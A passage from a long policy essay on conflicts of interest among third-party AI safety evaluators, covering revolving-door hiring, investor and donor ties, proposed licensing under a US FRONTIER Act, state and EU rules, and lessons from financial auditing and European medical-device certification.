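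An analyst who overrates a company and later takes a job there may have sincerely admired it, rather than traded a good rating for the job. Investors get a misleading rating either way, but a rule about job negotiations would catch only analysts who made such a trade. In AI evaluation, sincere admiration may be the more common cause. An evaluator who thinks Anthropic is the most responsible developer may read its safety evidence generously long before anyone mentions a job.

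*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. It measured toughness by how much money the agency recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the agency charged the chief executive. Enforcement was tougher on average when the lawyers later joined private firms that defend clients against the agency, though there was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

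The two results are consistent because the employers wanted different things. The lawyers went to law firms that defend companies and want people who have shown they can win cases. The analysts went to the companies they were rating, which gained nothing from a low rating. An AI evaluator who joins the developer they have just assessed is in a position closer to the analysts'.

But a developer's safety team may also want people who are good at finding problems, and an evaluator who offends one developer can look for work at another. Competition for staff therefore gives each developer less influence over evaluators, provided its staff are willing to hire its critics. This competition could also encourage an evaluator to be hard on one company to impress its rival, which is a reason for the employment question to cover competitors, as AEF-1's does for current jobs.

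OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million a year. If a friendlier report raised an evaluator's chance of a job there by five percentage points, it would be worth $75,000 a year to them in expected pay. A nonprofit would struggle to match that with a bonus for accuracy.

### Goodfire's investor

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, has taken investment from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which joined its $50 million funding round in April 2025. Bak-Coleman cites this as an example of the competitor gap in clause 2.2, but notes that the companies' announcements establish the investment and the assessment, not that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A minority share in a $50 million round usually wouldn't give an investor control. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment.

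Anthropic's stake in Goodfire creates a different danger from ordinary capture. Anthropic would gain if Goodfire embarrassed OpenAI, so any bias from the investment should make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI. Goodfire's interest in more work from OpenAI should make it more lenient. These biases may not cancel out, because the hope of a contract is more immediate than a minority shareholder's wishes.

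OpenAI can also protect itself. It chose Goodfire after Anthropic's investment was public, and it has a strong incentive to write contracts that stop its secrets from reaching a competitor. The public would have no such protection if Goodfire published an assessment of Anthropic's models. Clause 2.2 would then apply directly, but it would allow a stake too small to give Anthropic control.

Medical guideline panels have stricter rules on ties to competitors. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines together, and they count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company's product competes with one under discussion. A member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. The AI Evaluator Forum moved towards a similar rule in its September 2026 letter, which opposes ownership or governance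 of embedded evaluators by frontier AI companies in general, not just by the one under assessment. If the Forum meant to cover competitors, it should use the same wording in clause 2.2.

Goodfire was also reportedly in talks about a sale. A sale would raise the same problem as the job offer, on a larger scale, because the founders and investors would all have a reason to stay on good terms with likely buyers. Clause 2.2 would rule out calling Goodfire's work on OpenAI's models independent if OpenAI bought the company, but not if another developer did. None of the AEF-1 questions that Bak-Coleman quotes covers a sale still under negotiation.

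An evaluator set up as a public benefit corporation has shareholders, who may want a return within a few years. Developers are among the richest possible buyers of an AI safety company, so these shareholders could hope to sell to a company the evaluator assesses, even if nobody has yet made an offer. This doesn't affect charities such as METR, which have no shareholders.

### Family and friends

Bak-Coleman opens his second post with a story about a family of rag dolls. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to found an evaluator, which his father's charity funds. While he is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

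AEF-1 deals with shares held by an evaluator's spouse, equivalent partner or dependants. Transluce includes the same people in its rule on which financial interests require recusal, meaning that the evaluator takes no part in the evaluation. Neither covers an adult sibling, a close friend or a housemate.

These ties are common in a field as small as AI safety, and organisations can disclose them when they want to. Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It stated on the grant's web page that its head, Holden Karnofsky, lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. The disclosure was only a few sentences long but far more informative than a declaration about shares would have been.

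METR's question about what would reduce a reasonable outsider's trust is better than a longer list of relatives, because it has no fixed boundary. A rule that covered siblings would still miss housemates, and one that covered friends would require many people in the field to disclose their friendships. But METR's own staff have to imagine what the outsider would think. Someone from another organisation, such as a second evaluator, could give a more reliable answer.

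### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Bak-Coleman's last complaint about AEF-1 is that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This matters because some of the people who worry most about AI have also invested in it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose money supported Open Philanthropy, also took part.

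Moskovitz has reportedly since moved his stake into a charitable vehicle. Bak-Coleman expects people to offer this as a defence. It is a partial one, because the donor no longer gains when the company's value rises, although the charity does. If a foundation has 20% of its assets in one developer and the shares fall by half, it has 10% less to give away, and the evaluators it supports may receive less. An evaluator might then have a small financial interest in the developer even if it owns no shares.

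Transluce reports the share of its revenue that comes from developers' employees, but it counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave the money. The figure would therefore leave out an outside investor, or someone who left Anthropic with a fortune in shares a month before donating. Including donors with large direct stakes in developers would close most of this gap, although an evaluator would have to ask its donors what they own, and some might prefer to give elsewhere.

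Adan and colleagues view donors more favourably. They ask who controls the money, computing power and model access that an evaluation needs. They count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, because the funder can't withdraw it at will, but count free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed their own tests but lacked control of these resources never had more than partial independence. The finding follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a provider's approval. The distinction between grants and credits is still useful, because a donor with shares in a developer can usually punish an evaluator only when the grant comes up for renewal, whereas a developer can cut off credits at any time.

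The AEF-1 checklist covers the conditions of a single evaluation, so it doesn't cover dependence on a donor or a developer that builds up over several years. Bak-Coleman makes the same objection about evaluators' hope of future access.

### A shared outlook

Bak-Coleman's first post focuses more on how many donors the evaluators share than on any one donor. He mapped the links between AI companies, effective altruist charities and the Forum's twelve members. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, was METR's chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if charities funded by investors in BP and Shell had set up the groups that inspect those companies.

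The comparison is fair as far as public trust goes, but it leaves out why these donors give. Most fund evaluators because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas few oil investors have funded research into whether oil should exist. The donors' outlook could lead evaluators to exaggerate the danger of AI. It could also lead them to trust the developer whose staff share it, usually Anthropic, and so go easy on that company. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence against this leniency, though we don't know how METR would have treated the same report from a company with fewer friends in the field.

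A common outlook among evaluators matters most when they are expected to catch one another's mistakes. If three evaluators each miss 20% of serious problems independently, all three will miss the same problem less than 1% of the time. If half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a kind of harm that none of their donors cares about, all three will miss the same problem about 10% of the time. The market looks equally competitive from outside in both cases.

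Evaluators that share a donor don't necessarily share a blind spot, since they can use different methods and dislike each other's work. But a government or developer that wants a second opinion would do better to choose an evaluator whose funding and training differ from the first's. Consultants such as Accenture would bring a different outlook, but also commercial conflicts that METR doesn't have.

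### Disclosure, recusal and cooling-off periods

Defenders of ties to developers usually argue that nobody else knows enough. Few people have trained a frontier model without working for a company that makes them, and an evaluator that hired only outsiders might be easy to fool. This is a good reason not to ban former employees from evaluation altogether, but a much weaker reason to let them evaluate their old employer soon after leaving.

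An evaluator might have 25 technical staff, eight of whom left a developer in the past two years, two from each of four companies. A rule that barred all eight from assessing any developer would exclude about a third of its staff. If the rule barred them only from assessing their former employers, the evaluator would lose two people from an assessment of any of those four companies, and those two could still explain to colleagues how such companies work. Losing them would do more harm if they were the only experts on a subject, but the evaluator could then let them advise without deciding, as the heart associations do.

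Disclosing ties to developers is easy, but readers often don't know how to use the information. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about that incentive and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the increase. Perhaps the advisers felt freer to exaggerate because the guessers had been warned.

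Publishing an evaluation differs greatly from the experiment with a jar of coins, and evaluators have reputations to protect. Later experiments by Sah and Loewenstein were also more encouraging, as advisers who had to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it when they could. This suggests that disclosure works best for conflicts an evaluator can avoid. METR could have replaced a person who was looking for a job at Anthropic more easily than it could have replaced its donors.

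Evidence from rating agencies suggests that staff leaving for a developer are a greater concern than staff who came from one, but their moves are harder to regulate. California, where several developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that restrict whom people can work for. Many researchers would also refuse to join an evaluator if it meant staying out of the industry for years afterwards.

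American accounting law avoids the first problem by restricting the audit firm instead of the employee. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a firm can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. Copying this rule for AI could backfire because, with so few evaluators, a developer could get rid of a strict one for a year by hiring a member of its team.

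Under the Dodd-Frank Act, when an analyst goes to work for a company they helped to rate in the previous year, the credit rating agency must review whether the conflict influenced the rating and correct it if necessary. A similar rule would suit AI evaluators, who could review an assessment whenever someone who had recently worked on it left for the developer, and publish the result. The evaluator would need to keep the evidence and enough access to examine the system again. Developers would have to agree to this before the assessment began. Staff could still take jobs with developers, but they would know that a colleague was going to check their last report.

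## How governments license evaluators and check their work

Evaluators can write strict conflict-of-interest rules for themselves, but they can relax them when a developer objects. A government licence makes the rules harder to drop, because an evaluator that breaks them can lose the right to do evaluations. But the government then has to judge evaluators that usually know more about frontier models than it does.

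### Two outside checks in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on 23 July 2026, with four other members from both parties. Obernolte's office described it as part of a broader plan, the Great American AI Act, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House sent the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further progress in September. None of the 11 AI bills that got through committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

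The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets up two separate checks by outsiders:

| | Compliance audit (section 4(c)) | IVO assessment (section 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years |
| Question | Does the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the safeguards good enough? |
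| Who may do it | Any competent third party | Only an IVO with a federal licence |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Rules on money | No financial interest either way, and no payment tied to results | Left to regulation |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which then publishes a redacted copy | The government and the developer at the same time |

Both apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Perhaps seven of the eight American developers counted earlier would be big enough for the IVO assessment.

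The compliance audit is narrow. A developer that promises little in its framework can pass easily, although the government would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. The bill bars each from having a "financial interest" in the other but doesn't define the term. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would presumably stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, but not OpenAI. Free computing credits are harder to classify. A job offer to one of the auditor's staff might not count, though the auditor would have to disclose it in the report as a personal conflict.

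The IVO assessment leaves much more room for leniency. The IVO must judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. If an IVO accepted a fair amount of risk because it expected a model to speed up medical research, it would be hard to tell whether that was its honest judgment or an excuse for leniency.

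It is therefore odd that section 5 has no equivalent of the audit's rules on money. A regulator could, and probably would, ban fees that depend on an IVO's findings. But Congress has already written this ban for the less important check and could copy it in one sentence. Leaving the ban to the regulator gives developers a second chance to argue about it, when fewer people are watching.

The reporting rules are better. The government gets the IVO's report when the developer does, so the developer can't suppress a bad one. The IVO must describe any limits on its access, and officials can ask for the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. The public gets a redacted version. If a state or federal attorney general objects to the redactions, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, can review them. OpenAI's embedded evaluators have no comparable review, since they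 can complain about redactions only to people at OpenAI or its foundation.

After an IVO issues a report, the developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. Section 5 doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations, although later regulations could. If the IVO sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend use of the model. A critical report about anything less urgent wouldn't stop a release. A developer therefore has less reason to shop for a lenient IVO, but only because a strict one has less power over it.

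### Getting and losing a federal licence

To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests, its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would get problems fixed. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent "from the artificial intelligence industry". This is stricter than independence from the client because it would also cover ties to the client's competitors, which the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, largely allows if they are disclosed. Taken literally, the requirement might exclude Accenture because of its AI consulting, and perhaps any evaluator that relies on free computing from developers.

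The Under Secretary would decide how literally to take the bill's independence requirement, and would have 180 days to write the rules on conflicts of interest. Under the bill, those rules must require IVOs to report their funding and audit their own staff and leaders for independence. The bill doesn't mention job negotiations, former employers or donors' shareholdings. An IVO that audits its own staff will presumably find fewer problems than an outsider would.

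The bill also lists findings that require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. Most of them, such as a misleading application or a loss of independence, are familiar from other professions. Unusually, an IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out not to have achieved acceptable risk mitigation, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

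Leniency is profitable when *f* > *pV*. This rule discourages leniency by raising *V*, because an IVO that gives one undeserved pass could lose all its clients at once. It also gives an IVO a reason to put every doubt in writing. That is mostly good, but an IVO could protect itself by listing many minor warnings, and officials might then miss a serious one.

The rule applies only once the Under Secretary has made the finding, so an official reluctant to leave several large developers without an assessor could choose not to investigate. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences. If they had to publish their advice, it would be harder for an official to ignore it quietly.

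The Under Secretary could also order a repeat assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This power to order back-checks could be the most useful one in the bill. But the Under Secretary may have the developer obtain the second assessment, and the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it. In Gujarat, the researchers, not the plants, decided who did the back-checks. A developer that picks its own back-checker can look for a lenient one, as it can when picking the first IVO. The Under Secretary could prevent this by choosing the second IVO at random.

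Section 7 would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the IVO market. The GAO would count the licensed IVOs, compare their capacity with demand, look for barriers to entry and assess how independent they are from the industry. Since it doesn't answer to the Commerce Department, it could also say whether the department was licensing the wrong organisations. But its first report would be due within a year of enactment, and developers would have until a year after the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. The GAO might therefore have few or no assessments to examine for that report.

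### The states

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers related to outside audits of catastrophic risk. Several states have already acted. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) covers Illinois, California and Virginia, and Weil describes a pilot scheme in Connecticut.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, although Weil wrote that the bill had failed. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, announced the signing in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes.

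The version Weil had in mind failed, as the successive drafts on CalMatters' *SB 813* page (2026) show. The bill began as a measure on occupational therapists' records. Legislators replaced that with a plan for the attorney general to designate private bodies whose certificates would give developers a defence against injury lawsuits. They weakened the defence and then removed it. Next they proposed a new state commission to set both minimum and advanced standards, according to a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They finally dropped the commission too and gave a smaller job to the existing Government Operations Agency.

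| Law | What it does | Why a developer would use an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual independent audits of frontier developers, with rules on access, retention and publication | The law requires it |
| California SB 813 | Tells a state agency to write criteria for designating IVOs by 2028 | Voluntary, but a court can take an audit into account |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered ones from covered audits | Adds no duty to hire one |
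| Connecticut's pilot | Lets the consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs | Certification helps the company in court |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of licensing IVOs | None yet |

Of these, only the Illinois law requires developers to hire an auditor; SB 813 expressly doesn't. SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This cap stops a developer from overpaying an IVO as a reward, but not from underpaying it, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors.

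The agency must also set up standards working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These competitors may well oppose a rule that favours one company, as legislators may have hoped, but all of them would gain from a weak standard. Hadfield and Clark object to a similar arrangement in private standards bodies.

AB 1405 has the more useful conflict-of-interest rules. As CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the law, a registered auditor can't seek, negotiate for or accept a job with a company while auditing it. The METR employee who was in talks with Anthropic while assessing the company would probably have broken this rule if the assessment had been a covered audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate and remove the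 auditor from the register.

An earlier version also banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed amendments to further restrict moves between auditors and the companies they audit. The summary of the final law includes neither 12-month rule. An auditor can therefore start negotiating for a job with a company as soon as the audit ends, and a rule about negotiation doesn't cover an offer that both sides expect but haven't discussed.

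Supervising auditors also costs money. The agency estimated that the July 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis of *AB 1405* (2025). The earlier estimate for risk evaluations of six frontier developers was about $25 million a year. The register covers auditors of all kinds of AI systems, so the two figures don't measure the same market, but they suggest that proper supervision could cost a substantial fraction of what the evaluations do.

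Virginia's governor approved HB 797 in April 2026 (FastDemocracy, 2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, which seems to be the companion to HB 797, gave the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science until 1 November to report on whether licensing was feasible and which agency could run it. The Transparency Coalition, which advocates such laws, expects a licensing bill in early 2027. A bill in the New York State Senate would allow only state-accredited verifiers to do certain work on developers' annual reports. It would also require the responsible office to revise its rules each year to reflect changes in the verifier market and any gaps in verifiers' work, which seems sensible when methods go out of date so fast.

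### External evaluators under the EU's code

The European Union doesn't license evaluators of frontier models. Its AI Act sets duties for the developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets them show that they comply. Developers who sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess models that pose systemic risks, in addition to testing those models themselves.

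A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a similar one the developer has already assessed. The second is when the developer looked for an evaluator early enough, for example by advertising for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are. But the developer largely decides who counts as qualified, so a developer that doesn't want an evaluator has little reason to search hard.

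The code treats an evaluator as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. SB 813 uses nearly the same wording but leaves out "financial", presumably because it lets the developer pay the evaluator. The code's wording is stricter. An evaluator that gets a third of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting it, though a developer might argue that a fee isn't dependence.

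The EU's main protection against a lenient evaluator is the European Commission's power under the AI Act to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also demand access from the developer, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. These powers give it an advantage over the British and American institutes, which mostly depend on developers' cooperation, if it has enough skilled people to use them. The Commission's AI Office already pays METR for technical help, which suggests that it doesn't have all the staff it needs.

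*AI Audits*, a memo comparing the code with American state bills, proposes that developers use one set of documents for all of them, based on the report that the code requires for each model. This would save evaluators a lot of repeated work, but several governments could then miss the same mistake in an evaluation.

### Auditors before and after Enron

Supporters of licensed evaluators often point to financial auditing. The Transparency Coalition, for example, cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, to show that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor. But Andersen's partners approved the accounts even though they knew their reputation was valuable.

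Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which $25 million was for the audit and the rest for consulting and other work. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The firm could easily have afforded to lose the client, but the Houston partners who ran the audit could not, because Enron was their most important account. When Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. This weakens the argument that a very large evaluator such as Accenture has little to fear from losing one developer's fees, because the team that works with the developer may have a great deal to lose.

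In 2001, the large American audit firms mostly checked one another through peer review. Deloitte reviewed Andersen that year and gave its quality controls a clean report around the time that Enron went bankrupt. Deloitte competed with Andersen for clients, so in theory it had a reason to expose a lenient rival, but each firm also knew that a competitor would soon be reviewing it. This is a discouraging precedent for regulatory markets, which rely partly on rivals to watch each other.

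The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced peer review of listed companies' auditors with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Each year the board inspects every firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose particular audits and review the files to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

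In its 2024 inspections, the board found that firms had not gathered enough evidence in 39% of the audits it examined, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors choose riskier audits, so these rates overstate how common the problem is, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right answer. Even so, the rate at the largest firms isn't reassuring more than twenty years after Enron.

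These results are still more encouraging than the earlier clean reports. An overseer that keeps finding serious faults in powerful firms probably isn't captured. Improved results are harder to interpret, because auditors may have done better work or inspectors may have become more forgiving. The same will be true of AI evaluators. If a government licensed ten IVOs and reported after three years that all of them were doing excellent work, there would be reason for suspicion.

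Some evidence also suggests that inspections change what auditors do. Several countries refused for years to let the board inspect audit firms on their territory, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that refused access may have differed in other ways, but this comparison is better evidence than comparing audits before and after inspections began, because accounting changed in many ways after 2002.

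### Breast implants and Europe's private certifiers

Europe's system for medical devices is closer to a regulatory market. A manufacturer of a riskier device chooses and pays a private certifier, known as a notified body. National authorities approve the certifiers, and a certificate from any notified body lets the manufacturer sell throughout the EU.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants under this system. For years it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Around 300,000 women in about 65 countries received PIP implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of the implants were rupturing. A court later sent the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison.

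PIP's certifier was the German company TÜV Rheinland. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. PIP's staff could therefore hide the evidence before each visit. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying far less approved gel than it needed.

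TÜV Rheinland has always described itself as a victim of the fraud, and there is little sign that it knowingly helped PIP. The Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they did have to act if they saw evidence of a problem. So a certifier could follow the rules and still see only what the manufacturer wanted. An AI evaluator has much the same problem if it sees only the training runs and employees that the developer selects.

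Public inspectors did only slightly better. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about how it made saline-filled implants. PIP kept selling its silicone implants in Europe for another ten years.

Manufacturers could shop for a lenient certifier, though PIP didn't need to. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant similar in design to one that surgeons had stopped using because it was dangerous. They approached several certifiers, and a Czech one was prepared to approve it.

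The EU tightened the rules in 2013 and again with a new regulation in 2017. Several of the changes would make sense for AI:

- Experts from the Commission and other countries now join the national authority when it assesses a certifier.
- Certifiers must make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples.
- A manufacturer can't apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment, and it must tell a new certifier about any earlier refusal or withdrawn application.
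- Certifiers must tell one another when a manufacturer withdraws an application before they have reached a decision.

The last two directly target evaluator shopping, and they impose very little burden. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. A developer could leave an IVO after hearing informally that its next report would be bad, and the new IVO might never learn why it left.

Tighter supervision left Europe with fewer certifiers. It had about 80 at the time of the scandal and has approved only around 50 under the new rules. Some of those that disappeared were probably poor, but those that remained couldn't process applications fast enough. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules. Manufacturers' complaints had some merit, since a shortage of certifiers can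 keep useful devices from patients, but the shortage also gave them a good argument for weaker rules. AI evaluation would start with far fewer than 50 evaluators, so a government that set high standards could face the same pressure to weaken them within months.

### What a supervisor has to see

A supervisor can't judge an evaluator from its published reports alone, because a clean report could mean either that the developer had no problem or that the evaluator missed it. The audit board learned something useful only by examining the audit files.

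Comparing evaluators' results wouldn't help much either, because each evaluator would produce too few reports. If seven developers each needed two IVO reports a year, that would be 14 in all, or about five for each of three IVOs. Suppose an honest IVO finds a serious deficiency in 40% of its assessments and a lenient one reports one in only 20%. In a year with five reports each, the honest IVO would report a deficiency in at most one of them about 34% of the time, and the lenient IVO would do so in two or more about 26% of the time. It would take years to tell them apart, and by then their staff and methods would have changed. The developers also differ, so an IVO with the most careful clients would look lenient even if it were honest.

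The supervisor therefore has to examine individual assessments in depth. It needs the test results, the interview notes and the reasoning that led to the conclusion, including findings that the IVO considered and dropped. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet this need by requiring developers and IVOs to keep the reports and supporting materials for at least five years and show them to officials on request.

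The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to keep the model. A back-check two years later is much less useful if the only version left has different safeguards. The supervisor would also want a record of the tools, prompts and computing power used in each test, since a second team that gets a worse result may simply have tried less hard. Keeping a copy of every assessed model would create another target for thieves, but developers already store such copies.

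The regulator also needs to know about assessments that never produced a report, because they would show whether developers shop around for lenient evaluators. A list of every evaluator a developer approached, with the reason each engagement ended, would reveal this better than more disclosures about employees' shares.

Finally, the supervisor needs staff who can understand all this, and New York City's experience shows what happens without them. A 2021 city law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites it as a mandate too narrow to change much. Lucas Wright and colleagues found in 2024 that only 18 of 391 employers they checked had published an audit. Employers largely decided for themselves whether the law applied to them, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking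 it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city's consumer protection department missed the problems because it lacked the expertise. Nobody has suggested that the companies had captured the department, but the effect on them was about the same as if they had.

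### Whether capture moves up a level

A developer that can no longer influence its evaluator can try to influence the evaluator's supervisor. The audit industry provides an example of how supervision can be undermined. After doing badly in inspections, KPMG hired several people from the PCAOB. Some of them helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly from a PCAOB employee who was hoping for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff then went back over the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and other misconduct.

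The scandal suggests two simple precautions. A supervisor of AI evaluators should decide as late as possible which assessments to repeat, and tell as few people as possible. Its inspectors should also have a cooling-off period before joining an evaluator or a developer. The cooling-off rule might be easier to enforce for inspectors than for evaluators' staff, since governments already restrict what senior officials can do after they leave.

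Politicians can weaken a supervisor too. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints and can remove the board's members, and it has replaced much of the board after changes of administration. Erica Williams, who led the board while it was imposing record fines, left in 2025 at the request of the Commission's new chairman. A retired EY partner now leads the board. He may be an excellent choice, since few people know how to inspect a large company's audit without having done one. But Congress foresaw the risk of auditors supervising their own profession, and in 2002 it allowed exactly two of the board's five members to be current or former certified public accountants.

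The FRONTIER Act has no similar limit. It would give most of the power to one official, an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary would write the conflict rules, grant and revoke licences, order back-checks and decide disputes about redactions. A former executive of a developer could take the job. The bill would charge developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, but it provides no similar income for supervising IVOs, so the Under Secretary would need a budget from Congress every year for that work.

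In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, the first time the company had backed such a federal mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). This doesn't show that the bill is weak, because a company may sincerely want outside audits and may also prefer one set of federal rules to several state ones. But the bill could leave developers with only one supervisor to lobby. If it replaced Illinois' audit requirement, a developer that won over the Under Secretary wouldn't have to worry about Illinois. State attorneys general could still receive the IVOs' reports and sue developers, which would preserve part of the check. California's register might also survive, because it regulates auditors, not developers.

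When supervisors must accept one another's decisions, a lenient one can attract business to the evaluators it licenses. European manufacturers could use a certifier from any member country, so a national authority that was lenient with its certifiers could bring them business from the whole continent. The joint assessments introduced after the PIP scandal were meant to stop this. Fathom's proposal that American states recognise one another's certificates would recreate the problem. Developers could then choose a state as well as an evaluator, and a state that hoped to attract evaluation companies would have a reason to be lenient. States could avoid this if they shared reports but each decided whether to accept them.

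So a supervisor can be captured too, but it is harder for a developer to capture than an evaluator it hires. The developer can't dismiss the supervisor or take its business elsewhere. It has to lobby officials or legislators, and some of that leaves a public record. A supervisor also sees the work of several evaluators, so a developer that wanted to hide a problem from it would have to make sure none of them reported it.

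Someone also has to check the supervisor's work. The Comptroller's review in New York is a good model because it repeated the department's work and compared the answers instead of relying on the department's own account. The Government Accountability Office could do the same for AI by having an outside team re-examine the evidence behind a few of the assessments the Under Secretary accepted each year. The FRONTIER Act calls for a report from the office on the market, which is useful but much less likely to expose a supervisor's failures.

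## Liability and insurance as a check on evaluators

Losing its licence deprives an evaluator of future business, but a lawsuit could also take money it already has. If people harmed by an AI system could sue the evaluator that passed it, leniency would be profitable only when *f* > *pV* + *hD*, rather than whenever *f* > *pV*. Here *h* is the chance that an undeserved pass leads to harm for which a court holds the evaluator liable, and *D* is what the evaluator then pays.

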